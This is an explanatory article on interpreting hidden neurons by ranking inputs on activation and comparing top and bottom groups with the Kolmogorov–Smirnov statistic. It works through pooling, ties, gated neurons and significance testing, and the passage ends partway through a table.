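# Identifying what a hidden neuron responds to by comparing its top and bottom activating inputs

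## Neurons, activations and the inputs that drive them

Comparing top and bottom activating inputs is a method for finding out what a single neuron in a trained neural network responds to. The analyst runs a dataset through the network, records the neuron's output for each input, and ranks the inputs by that output. The inputs with the highest outputs form one group and those with the lowest form another. The analyst then measures properties of the inputs, such as the brightness of an image or the length of a sentence, and looks for properties whose distribution differs between the groups. A common measure of this difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves. Researchers have mostly used these steps separately and for different purposes.

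The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone who wants to know what a part of a network does therefore has to study it after training. This involves finding out what makes the part active and how its activity affects the rest of the network. Comparing the top and bottom activating inputs addresses the first of these questions.

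### What a hidden neuron computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many small computing units, the neurons. The first layer holds the input and the last gives the output. Every layer in between is a hidden layer. A hidden neuron takes the numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

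z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

a = f(z)

The result a is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights and the bias, while the designer chooses the activation function f. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* gives an example of a neuron with three inputs. Its weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its bias is 0.5, and the input values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding these to the bias gives z = 0.87. A sigmoid turns this into an activation of 0.70, while a ReLU would leave it at 0.87.

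In this example, the third input has by far the largest weight but contributes the least, because its value is only 0.1. What drives a neuron in practice therefore depends on the inputs the network receives as well as on the weights. Deeper in the network, the weights are even harder to interpret, because each x is the activation of an earlier neuron whose own meaning is unknown.

The neuron's label is no help either. Researchers refer to hidden neurons by layer and number, as in "neuron 221 in layer 12", and the number is only an address. An input neuron has a meaning because somebody decided that it would hold, say, the red value of a certain pixel. An output neuron has one because the training labels tie it to a category. Nobody makes such a decision for a hidden neuron. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum over the hidden neurons,

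v₁f(z₁) + v₂f(z₂) + … + vₘf(zₘ),

where vⱼ is the outgoing weight of neuron j, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. One can swap neuron 5 with neuron 90, along with their weights and biases, and the network computes exactly what it did before. The same holds in deeper networks. Hidden neurons "have no inherent ordering", in the words of *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023).

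A neuron's layer gives a rough hint of what it responds to. In image networks, early layers tend to contain detectors for edges and curves, and later layers detectors for things like wheels and floppy ears (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*). In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every place in an image, a neuron's position on the grid also determines which part of the image feeds it, but its layer and position aren't enough to identify what it responds to there.

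The raw size of an activation means little. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains why for activation functions such as ReLU, where doubling the sum doubles the output. Doubling the weights and bias of the example neuron raises its ReLU activation from 0.87 to 1.74, but halving its outgoing weights at the same time leaves everything downstream unchanged. An activation of 1.74 in one neuron therefore does not indicate a stronger response than 0.87 in another. Rescaling does not change the order in which a neuron's activations place the inputs, which is a good reason to work with ranks.

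The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, uses the word only for values immediately after the activation function in one type of layer of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. Other work uses it for any coordinate of any internal list of numbers. The difference matters when interpreting results, because such coordinates can be strongly negative, while the output of a ReLU neuron is never below zero.

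### Features, directions and concepts

A feature here means a measurable property of an input. Brightness is a feature of an image, length is a feature of a sentence, and magnetisation (the average alignment of the atomic spins) is a feature of a simulated magnet. An analyst can measure any of these from the input alone.

Much of the literature uses the word "feature" for something inside the network. Olah and colleagues call features the fundamental units of neural networks and identify them with directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times the activation of one neuron plus 0.6 times that of another. A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. In a comparison of methods from neuroscience and interpretability, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) likewise define features as meaningful neural representations.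 Sharkey and colleagues note that people use the word for several ideas.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses separate notation for a property of the data and the feature direction that carries its value inside the network. A property such as "is written in French" has a value for each input. The distinction matters here because this method compares something measured outside the network with a number read from inside it. Using one word for both makes it easy to move from "French sentences activate this neuron" to "this neuron is the network's representation of French", which is a much larger claim.

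A concept is a feature that is either present or absent, such as whether an image contains a crosswalk. Any numerical feature can be turned into a concept by choosing a threshold, as when length becomes "longer than twenty words". The simplest hypothesis about a hidden neuron is that its activation is high when one particular concept is present and low when it is absent.

Many neurons do not fit that hypothesis because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share, they used feature visualization, which adjusts an artificial image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. This produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts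 as distinct things.

One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and several features contribute to the same neuron's activation. Shi and colleagues accept that this can happen but warn against inferring superposition from a polysemantic neuron. Orthogonal feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they do not line up with the neurons, and polysemantic neurons occur in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. A method that examines one neuron at a time can show that the neuron is polysemantic, but showing superposition requires finding more features than neurons across a whole layer.

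Some researchers doubt that the neuron is the right unit of study because neurons can be polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues hold that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, and He and colleagues report a similar lesson from neuroscience, where the activity profiles of single cells were often not enough to understand a computation. This objection weakens broad claims about individual neurons more than it weakens the ranking procedure, because a direction in activation space also gives one number per input, and an analyst can rank inputs by that number too.

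Ablation means switching a neuron off, or fixing its value, to see what changes in the output. Suppose the example neuron, with its sigmoid activation of 0.70, feeds an output through a weight of 2. It adds 1.40 to that output. Setting the activation to zero removes the 1.40. Fixing it at an average value of, say, 0.60 removes only 0.20, so the measured effect depends on the replacement value. Ablation measures a neuron's effect on the output, which can be small even when the neuron responds cleanly to a feature, because later layers may hardly use that feature.

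### Looking only at the top examples

The older method is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey, describes this as perhaps the simplest way to use a dataset to characterise a neuron. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues found neurons in image networks that respond to related images, and Zeiler and Fergus obtained a similar result from the top image patches. Zhou and colleagues in 2015 and Bau and colleagues in 2017 used top images to find neurons for particular objects in scenes. Researchers have also applied the method to text, using sentences or short excerpts instead of patches. In 2023, Bills and colleagues partly automated it by giving a language model the top excerpts, with each word fragment's activation on a scale such as 0 to 10, and having it write the description. *Circuit Insights* (2025) still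 uses such descriptions as a baseline, and cites earlier findings that more than five to ten excerpts add little.

The habit has a weakness that more excerpts would not fix, because the viewer chooses the description. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023), which presents a visualisation tool, deliberately leaves the naming to a human observer. It describes one neuron as responding to animals or birds in water and another to ancient buildings, while for some neurons the top images share no apparent property. Pictures of birds in water also share water, ripples and perhaps a lot of blue. Sarkar and colleagues also tested their neurons on sketches, found similar subjects among the top images, and concluded that the neurons do not depend on colour. But the water neuron's highest activation on sketches was only 61.4% of its highest on photographs, compared with 86.6% for the building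 neuron, so the photographs may well contain something that "birds in water" leaves out.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among Quora questions, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in layer 12 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences reported events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have confidently described what the neuron responds to.

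Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
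| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random sentences scored lower than the rest, so the annotators were seeing real similarities among the top sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these partly to the model placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction include a cluster of related ones. A visible pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role, since an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces one about as often. The samples are small and come from the final layer of one model, and two earlier layers were checked only informally, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that neurons and random directions scored nearly the same.

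A second weakness is that, even if every viewer agreed on the description, a list of top inputs would not show whether the shared property is also common among inputs that barely activate the neuron. Suppose nine in ten images in a dataset show outdoor scenes, and a neuron's activation is unrelated to whether a scene is outdoors. The neuron's top ten images would all be outdoor scenes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If only half the dataset showed outdoor scenes, the probability would be about one in a thousand. The top ten would look the same in both cases, so a viewer would need to see the rest of the dataset to distinguish them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in their random sets, 14% of which contained a pattern that both annotators saw. They attribute this to the topics that dominate each dataset.

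It is also hard to notice what is missing from a list of top activating inputs. In the Quora questions, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Someone reading only the ten top questions would have no reason to notice that this word was missing, but comparing them with the lowest-ranked questions would reveal the difference. Inputs with middling activations can be informative too. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) presents a case, for output rather than hidden neurons, in which such inputs revealed a known bias that the maximal examples did not.

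Some researchers therefore also examine inputs that activate a neuron weakly or not at all. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) compares images that drive a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum activation with images that reach at most 20%, and searches for a description that fits the first set and excludes the second. With both sets, an analyst can determine which features separate the inputs that excite the neuron from those that do not, rather than only looking for what the top inputs share.

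## Ranking the inputs and forming the top and bottom groups

The procedure starts from a trained network, a dataset and a list of features. It has six steps:

1. Choose a dataset of N inputs, and measure every feature on every input.
2. Run the inputs through the network and record one activation per neuron for each input.
3. Pick a neuron and sort the inputs from its highest activation to its lowest.
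4. Put the first qN inputs in the top group and the last qN in the bottom group. The cut-off fraction q can be at most one half.
5. For each feature, compare the values in the two groups and record how much they differ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other neurons, and enter the results in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature.

Each row of the table shows which features differ between a neuron's two groups, and each column shows which neurons have groups that differ in that feature. The table includes only the features the analyst thought to measure. If a neuron responds to stripes and the analyst measured only brightness and contrast, the contrast column may well show a difference, because striped images have high contrast, but the table won't identify stripes as the cause. The choice of dataset also matters, because the same neuron can seem to respond to different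 things in different datasets, as neuron 221 in BERT did.

One example uses twenty photographs, a neuron with a sigmoid activation function, and a single feature, brightness, which is scored from 0 to 10. With q = 25%, the top and bottom groups contain five photographs each.

| Group | Activations, highest first | Brightness of the same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Top (ranks 1–5) | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85 | 8, 9, 5, 8, 7 |
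| Neither (ranks 6–15) | 0.78, 0.69, 0.58, 0.47, 0.43, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.20 | 7, 8, 6, 7, 5, 6, 7, 4, 6, 5 |
| Bottom (ranks 16–20) | 0.16, 0.12, 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 | 6, 3, 5, 2, 4 |

The brightness values, sorted, are 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 in the top group and 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in the bottom group. The averages are 7.4 and 4.0, so the photographs that excite this neuron tend to be brighter. The ranges overlap, since the darkest photograph in the top group has a value of 5 and the brightest in the bottom group has 6. The comparison does not use the order within each group, so the photograph with the highest activation counts no more than the one in fifth place. It also does not use the ten photographs in the middle.

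Sorting the inputs is fast, but getting their activations may not be. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) describes a database system for finding the inputs that most activate a chosen neuron or group of neurons. It reports that storing all the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier, for 10,000 images takes 1.35 terabytes. With nothing stored, each query on a late layer took about two minutes, almost all of it spent running the network. An analyst who wants the whole table of activations can avoid most of this storage and recomputation by running the network once on each image and keeping a single number per neuron and image. For 2,000 neurons and 10,000 images, at four bytes per number, the table takes up 80 megabytes.

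### Reducing an input to one activation

A neuron often has several activations per input, not the single one assumed in step 2. In a convolutional network, a neuron applied over a 7 by 7 grid of positions has 49 activations. In a language model, a neuron has one activation for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the text. The analyst has to reduce these to a single number, which is called pooling, usually by taking the maximum, the mean or, for text, the activation at the last token.

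The choice can reorder the inputs completely. Here are three texts of four tokens each:

| Text | Activation at each token | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 0 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Text A ranks first by maximum activation, text B by mean activation and text C by activation at the last token. The maximum suits a neuron that responds to a single word or a small object, because one strong response is enough to put the input in the top group. The mean suits a neuron that responds to something spread over the whole input, such as the language of a text or the texture of a surface, but a brief strong response in a long text may barely raise it. The last token suits models that read from left to right, since only the final position can draw on the whole text. But the activation there may depend largely on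 which token comes last. If half the texts end in a full stop and the others break off in mid-sentence, the ranking may mostly reflect that difference.

Ranking texts by their maximum activation favors long texts, because each additional token gives the neuron another chance to reach a high value. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of producing a strong activation, independently of the others. A text of 10 tokens then contains at least one strong activation with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and a text of 100 tokens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Long texts would fill the top group and short texts the bottom group, and the neuron would appear to respond to text length. Ranking by the mean instead tends to put short texts in both groups, because their averages vary more.

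Cutting all texts to the same length removes most of the problem. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) do roughly this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a Transluce study that ranks excerpts of up to 95 tokens by the maximum activation within each. Thirty of those tokens were the standard opening of a chat with the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a model that processes text from left to right, later text cannot affect the activations on the opening, so they are identical for every excerpt. If a neuron's activation peaks there, every excerpt has at least that maximum and many of them tie. An analyst should therefore take the maximum only over the tokens that differ between excerpts.

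Pooling also discards the location of the activation. A neuron may respond to a bright patch in the corner of a dark photograph, and the brightness of the whole photograph will not reveal this. With max pooling, the analyst can record the position of the maximum along with its value, then measure the feature around that position. Mean pooling has no single position to record, so the features have to describe the whole input.

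### Ties at zero

For a sigmoid neuron, the bottom group contains the inputs with the lowest weighted sum z, which give the outputs closest to zero. But a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for every input with a negative sum, so the order of those inputs in the ranking is arbitrary.

Suppose the twenty photographs went through a neuron with the same weights and bias but a ReLU instead of a sigmoid. A sigmoid gives more than 0.5 when z is positive and less than 0.5 when it is negative, so the eight photographs above 0.5 would still have positive activations, and the other twelve would tie at zero. The top group would stay the same, but the bottom group could be any five of the twelve, which allows 792 different groups. The bottom group's average brightness could range from 3.6, if it contained the five darkest photographs, to 6.4, if it contained the five brightest. Its difference from the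 top group's average of 7.4 could therefore range from 1.0 to 3.8, depending only on how the tie was broken.

Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, so the bottom group consists of the inactive photographs that come last in the file. Image collections are often sorted by category, so the bottom group might come largely from one category. This is worse than a random choice, because the group would differ from the top group in many features unrelated to the neuron.

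When many inputs tie at zero, the analyst can draw the bottom group at random from them or use them all. Another option is to rank the inputs by the pre-activation z, which has no such ties. This keeps the order of the inputs with positive activations, so the top group stays the same as long as there are enough of them. The bottom group then holds the inputs with the lowest z, which makes it stable but slightly changes what the comparison measures. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whether z is −0.1 or −10, so a feature that separates two inactive inputs reflects the neuron's weights but does not affect later layers through this neuron. To find out what the neuron passes on, I expect a random draw from the zeros to be safer.

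Ties can affect the top group as well. If a dataset has 10,000 inputs and q is 5%, the top group holds 500 inputs. If a neuron has a positive activation on only 80 inputs, the other 420 are chosen arbitrarily from those with zero activation. A dead neuron has zero activation on every input, so its inputs can't be ranked. Its row in the table should stay empty, because the comparison would otherwise be between the first and last inputs in the file.

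Designers of language models have largely moved away from ReLU, partly to avoid dead neurons, according to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025). The common replacements are smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies its input z by the sigmoid of z. The result is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for very negative z. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.3.

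The dip removes the exact ties but makes the bottom group harder to interpret. At z = −5 the activation is −0.03, and at z = −10 it is −0.0005. The lowest activations belong to inputs with a mildly negative z, while inputs with a strongly negative z rank above them, next to those with z near zero. Ranking by activation therefore gives a different bottom group from ranking by pre-activation. The small negative values can also matter to the model's output. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that removing only the negative pre-activations of a small group of neurons in early layers damaged a model's grammar far more than doing the same to control neurons.

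### When the low end is a response of its own

Some activation functions give large negative outputs. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, maps z to a value between −1 and 1, with tanh(2) = 0.96 and tanh(−2) = −0.96. A value of −0.96 affects the next layer as strongly as 0.96 does, but in the opposite direction. Inputs that leave the neuron inactive have activations near zero, so they fall inside the ranking, often near its middle. Comparing the top and bottom groups then compares two strong responses and doesn't reveal the features they share. If a tanh neuron is strongly positive for photographs lit from the left and strongly negative for those lit from the right, both groups may be equally bright, and comparing them would not show that the neuron is inactive on dark photographs.

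The same issue arises in current language models, many of which use gated neurons. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use a version called SwiGLU. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies one by the Swish of the other:

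activation = Swish(gate sum) × linear sum

| Gate sum | Linear sum | Swish of the gate sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

When the gate sum is strongly positive, the sign of the linear sum determines whether the activation is strongly positive or strongly negative. When the gate sum is strongly negative, the activation stays close to zero. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the model's running internal state, and a negative one subtracts it.

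*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that the activations of a neuron in Google's Gemma 3 4B have a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. Nearly all strong activations have a positive gate sum. Their linear sums are positive about as often as negative, and each sign corresponds to a different direction in the input. For a neuron like this, the bottom group is a second set of strong responses.

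Which end of a gated neuron's ranking counts as the top is a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged. But the reversal also flips the sign of every activation, so the top and bottom groups trade places. Examining only the highest activations therefore means choosing one end arbitrarily.

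A neuron's largest positive and negative activations can differ considerably in size. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons in the language model OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens of its training data. Neuron 30.10972 had a largest positive activation of 2.67 and a largest negative one of −6.14. On its negative side, it promotes the word "when" in contexts that call for an expression of time. Another neuron, which promotes "well", reached 18.63 on the positive side and only −3.66 on the negative side. They found that the side with the larger activations was often easier to interpret. However, they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so the pattern may not hold across the model.

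Sometimes the top and bottom examples each have a recognisable theme. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose top examples, with activations around 2.8, are computer code containing comparison and minus signs and a formal text about positive and negative numbers. Its bottom examples, with activations as low as −4.53, concern delay and duration, such as a sentence about something that did not happen until 1817. Comparing the two groups would reveal many differences, including the presence of code, but would not show whether each difference belongs to the positive or the negative response.

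Choi and colleagues treat positive and negative activations separately. For every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they collected the excerpts with the most positive activations in one set and those with the most negative in another. A language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each set, and a second model used each description to try to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts. For each set, they kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations. This produced 917,504 descriptions, two for each of the 458,752 neurons. In a comparison on 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.61, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert.

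Researchers have found that a neuron's positive and negative activations often occur on related texts. One neuron has its most negative activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest, including Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive on phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast". Comparing the two groups directly would correctly find the contrast between west and east, but it could easily miss that both groups are about places, since place names would be frequent in each.

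Later work suggests that the negative descriptions are useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used them to trace how the same model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They label each neuron with its sign, and 13 of the 23 neurons they picked out as most meaningful for the Dallas question have a minus sign. One of these is L23/N8079-, neuron 8079 in layer 23. Its negative side responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, so an analyst who treated its bottom group as inactive inputs would misread it. By scaling this neuron's activation, Arora and colleagues could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of their 50 questions.

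Treating positive and negative activations separately requires pooling them differently. If texts are ranked by their maximum activation, a text ranks low whenever the neuron is not strongly positive anywhere in it, so finding strongly negative responses requires ranking by the minimum instead. A text with activations 6, −5, 0 and 0 is then near the positive end of one ranking and the negative end of the other, so it can enter both groups. This is harmless if each group is compared separately with inactive texts, but it makes a direct comparison between the two groups less clear.

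### Where to draw the boundary

The procedure above puts a fixed share of the inputs in each group. Another option is to set the boundaries at percentages of the neuron's maximum activation, as in the study of image neurons that used 80% and 20%.

Selecting a fixed share of the inputs gives every neuron groups of the same size, which makes the rows of the table easier to compare. Because this method uses only ranks, a single extreme activation cannot move the boundary. However, if the neuron responds strongly to only a few inputs, the top group may also contain inputs with weak activations. Setting the cutoff at a share of the maximum activation guarantees that the top inputs all have activations of similar strength, but does not control the group sizes.

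The group sizes can vary widely, as the twenty photographs show. With the sigmoid, 80% of the maximum is 0.776 and 20% is 0.194, which puts six photographs in the high group and five in the low group. With the ReLU, the top eight activations are 3.48, 2.94, 2.44, 1.99, 1.73, 1.27, 0.80 and 0.32. The boundaries are 2.78 and 0.70, which puts two photographs in the high group and thirteen in the low group. Adding one unusual photograph with an activation of 10 would reduce the high group to that photograph alone.

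Skewed activations like these are common. He, Daum and colleagues divided each neuron's inputs into partitions with equal numbers of inputs to make searching faster, because partitions covering equal ranges of activation would have adapted poorly to the skew. The same reasoning also applies to forming the top and bottom groups.

For gated neurons, setting a boundary at a share of the maximum activation can badly misgroup the inputs. The largest positive activation of neuron 30.10972 was 2.67, so a lower boundary at 20% would be 0.53. The low group would then contain both the inactive inputs and those with the neuron's strongest responses, which are negative and reach −6.14. An analyst who prefers boundaries based on activation needs separate ones for positive and negative values.

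*Circuit Insights* samples texts from across the activation range instead of forming two groups. It sorts texts into 20 bins by their maximum activation and draws 100 texts, giving extra weight to bins with few members so that the sample covers both weak and strong activations. The paper applies this method to units trained to be active on few inputs, and describes focusing on the highest activations as more sensible for ordinary neurons, whose activations are often noisy. Choi and colleagues focus on the highest activations, but note that some model behaviour depends on neurons whose activations lie lower in the distribution, where their neuron descriptions may not apply.

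### What to compare the top group with

The bottom group is only one possible reference for the top group. The analyst could also use inputs from the middle of the ranking, a random sample, or the whole dataset. For the sigmoid neuron and its twenty photographs, the choice gives these results:

| Reference group | Average brightness | Difference from the top group's 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom five | 4.0 | 3.4 |
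| Middle ten | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| All fifteen outside the top group | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Whole dataset | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The bottom group gives the largest difference here, 3.4, because brightness tends to rise with activation throughout the ranking. This makes it a sensitive choice for spotting a feature, but a gap between two extremes doesn't show much about how unusual the top photographs are. The whole dataset is the natural reference for that. Because it includes the top group, the difference from the whole dataset is always (1 − q) times the difference from the inputs outside the top group, in this case 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.5. A random sample of the dataset estimates the same quantity with some added noise, and is useful when measuring a feature on every input would take too long.

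Choi and colleagues use random texts when scoring descriptions, testing each description on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. A description as broad as "English text" would lead to high predicted activations on the random excerpts too, which would lower its score. With only five random excerpts, a description that is somewhat too broad could still go undetected.

For tanh and gated neurons, the inactive inputs, whose activations are close to zero, are the most informative reference. One can compare both the top group and the bottom group with them. In the coastal example, both comparisons would show that place names are more frequent than usual, and comparing the top and bottom groups directly would add the contrast between east and west. The middle of the ranking is a good source of inactive inputs only if positive and negative activations are about equally common, but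 selecting inputs by closeness to zero works in either case.

All these reference groups can differ from the top group in ways that have little to do with the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to the corded coat of the komondor, a large white dog. Its top images show dogs and its bottom images might show bridges and teapots, so "dog", "white" and "animal" would all separate the groups. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, a method designed to remove such labels. It searches for images that resemble the top images in everything except the neuron's response.

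FALCON analyzes the outputs of a network's final layer. Each output gives one number per image, so it can be used to rank images just as a neuron's activation can. The high group contains the images above a fixed activation threshold, and FALCON keeps only the outputs with more than ten such images, roughly 20% of the total. For each high image, the method cuts out the region most responsible for the activation and finds the five best-matching captions in a collection of 400 million. It then scores the words in those captions by how well the captions containing them fit the images.

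An image enters the low group if it meets two conditions:

aᵢ < ε and r · m ≥ 0.7

Here aᵢ is the image's activation on output i, and ε is the average activation of that output. The list r contains the image's activations on all the other outputs, and m is the average of these lists over the high group. The product r · m is large when the image resembles the high group on those other outputs. The rule only requires aᵢ to be below average, and selection depends mostly on this resemblance. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates several methods for describing neurons, loosely summarises this step as collecting the least activating images.

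For the komondor output, the highest-scoring words were "white" at 0.37 and "dog" at 0.30, followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The low group also produced "white" and "dog", so FALCON discarded both and kept the other four. Otherwise, the top two labels would have been the least specific. For another output, the low images also showed vans and similar vehicles, so only "ambulance" and "side" remained in the description.

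The rule has two weaknesses. It uses the network's other outputs to measure resemblance, so if one of those also responds to corded coats, images of corded coats may enter the low group and cause the rule to discard the correct label. It also discards any word that appears among the low images, even if the word is much more common among the high ones. A neuron that responds to white dogs far more often than to brown ones would lose the label "white" if a few white dogs activated it weakly. Comparing how often a property occurs in each group, or how its values are distributed, keeps that information.

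## Measuring the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the whole distribution of a feature in the top group with its distribution in the bottom group. It is built from each group's empirical cumulative distribution, which gives the share of the group with a value of x or less:

F_top(x) = (number of top inputs with a value ≤ x) / n

F_bottom(x) = (number of bottom inputs with a value ≤ x) / m

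Here n and m are the sizes of the groups. Both curves climb from 0 to 1 in steps as x increases. The KS distance D is the largest vertical gap between them:

D = sup |F_top(x) − F_bottom(x)|

The symbol "sup" stands for supremum, which for two finite groups is the maximum over all x. D is 0 when the curves coincide, and 1 when every value in one group lies below every value in the other. According to *Computing the Cumulative Distribution Function and Quantiles* (2018), Kolmogorov introduced the empirical curve in 1933 to ask how close a sample comes to the theoretical distribution behind it. Comparisons between two samples came later.

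For the twenty photographs, the brightness values were 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 in the top group and 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in the bottom group:

| Brightness x | F_bottom(x) | F_top(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.8** |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gap is widest at x = 6. All five bottom photographs have a brightness of 6 or less, but only one of the five top photographs does, so D = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A threshold just above 6 therefore puts nine of the ten photographs in the correct group. When the groups are the same size, the best single threshold classifies a fraction (1 + D)/2 of the inputs correctly, which is 75% for D = 0.5 and 55% for D = 0.1.

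D depends only on the order of the values, so taking the logarithm of every sentence length leaves it unchanged. Because D also has no units, an analyst can compare the brightness column of the results table with the contrast column.

Code that computes D can go wrong when values repeat. *Consistent Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection via the Sparsest k-Subgraph Problem* (Hara, Katsuki and colleagues, 2017) uses D to find which features differ between two datasets, the same task as step 5 of the procedure. Its printed algorithm walks through both sorted lists and, at a tie, moves forward one place in each. If one group consists of four zeros and the other of a single zero, this gives D = 0.75, although the distributions are identical. Correct code moves past every copy of the tied value in both lists before measuring the gap.

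### How often chance produces a large D

With only five photographs in each group, chance alone could produce a D of 0.8. To see how easily, suppose brightness has nothing to do with the neuron. Then, if no two brightness values are equal, the 252 possible arrangements of five top and five bottom photographs in order of brightness are equally likely. Each arrangement corresponds to a ten-step walk that starts and ends at 0, going up one step for each bottom photograph and down one step for each top photograph. D is at least 0.8 exactly when the walk reaches +4 or −4.

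*Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary* (Cui, Li and Liu, 2025) sets out the classical way to count these walks. Flipping every step after a walk first reaches +4 makes it end at +8 instead of 0, which requires nine steps up and one down. There are ten such walks, one for each position of the downward step. Another ten reach −4, and no ten-step walk can reach both. The p-value, the probability of a D of at least 0.8 if there is no real difference, is therefore 20/252, or about 0.08.

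However, the photographs include a tie. One photograph in each group has a brightness of 5, so the gap can only be measured after counting both. This rules out eight of the twenty arrangements, leaving a probability of 12/252, or about 0.048. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05, so whether the result is significant depends on how the calculation treats ties. The evidence is weak on either calculation. Without ties, the average D between two random groups of five is 0.46, and only complete separation, which has a probability of 2/252, would clearly pass the threshold.

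For larger groups, statisticians use an approximation that Smirnov derived. It gives the probability that D exceeds λ√((n + m)/(nm)) as an infinite series whose first term, 2e^(−2λ²), is accurate enough for small probabilities. Setting this term to 0.05 gives λ = 1.36, so the critical value at the 5% level is

D = 1.36 √((n + m)/(nm))

| Inputs in each group | D needed at the 5% level | Average D by chance |
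|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 (exact count) | 0.46 |
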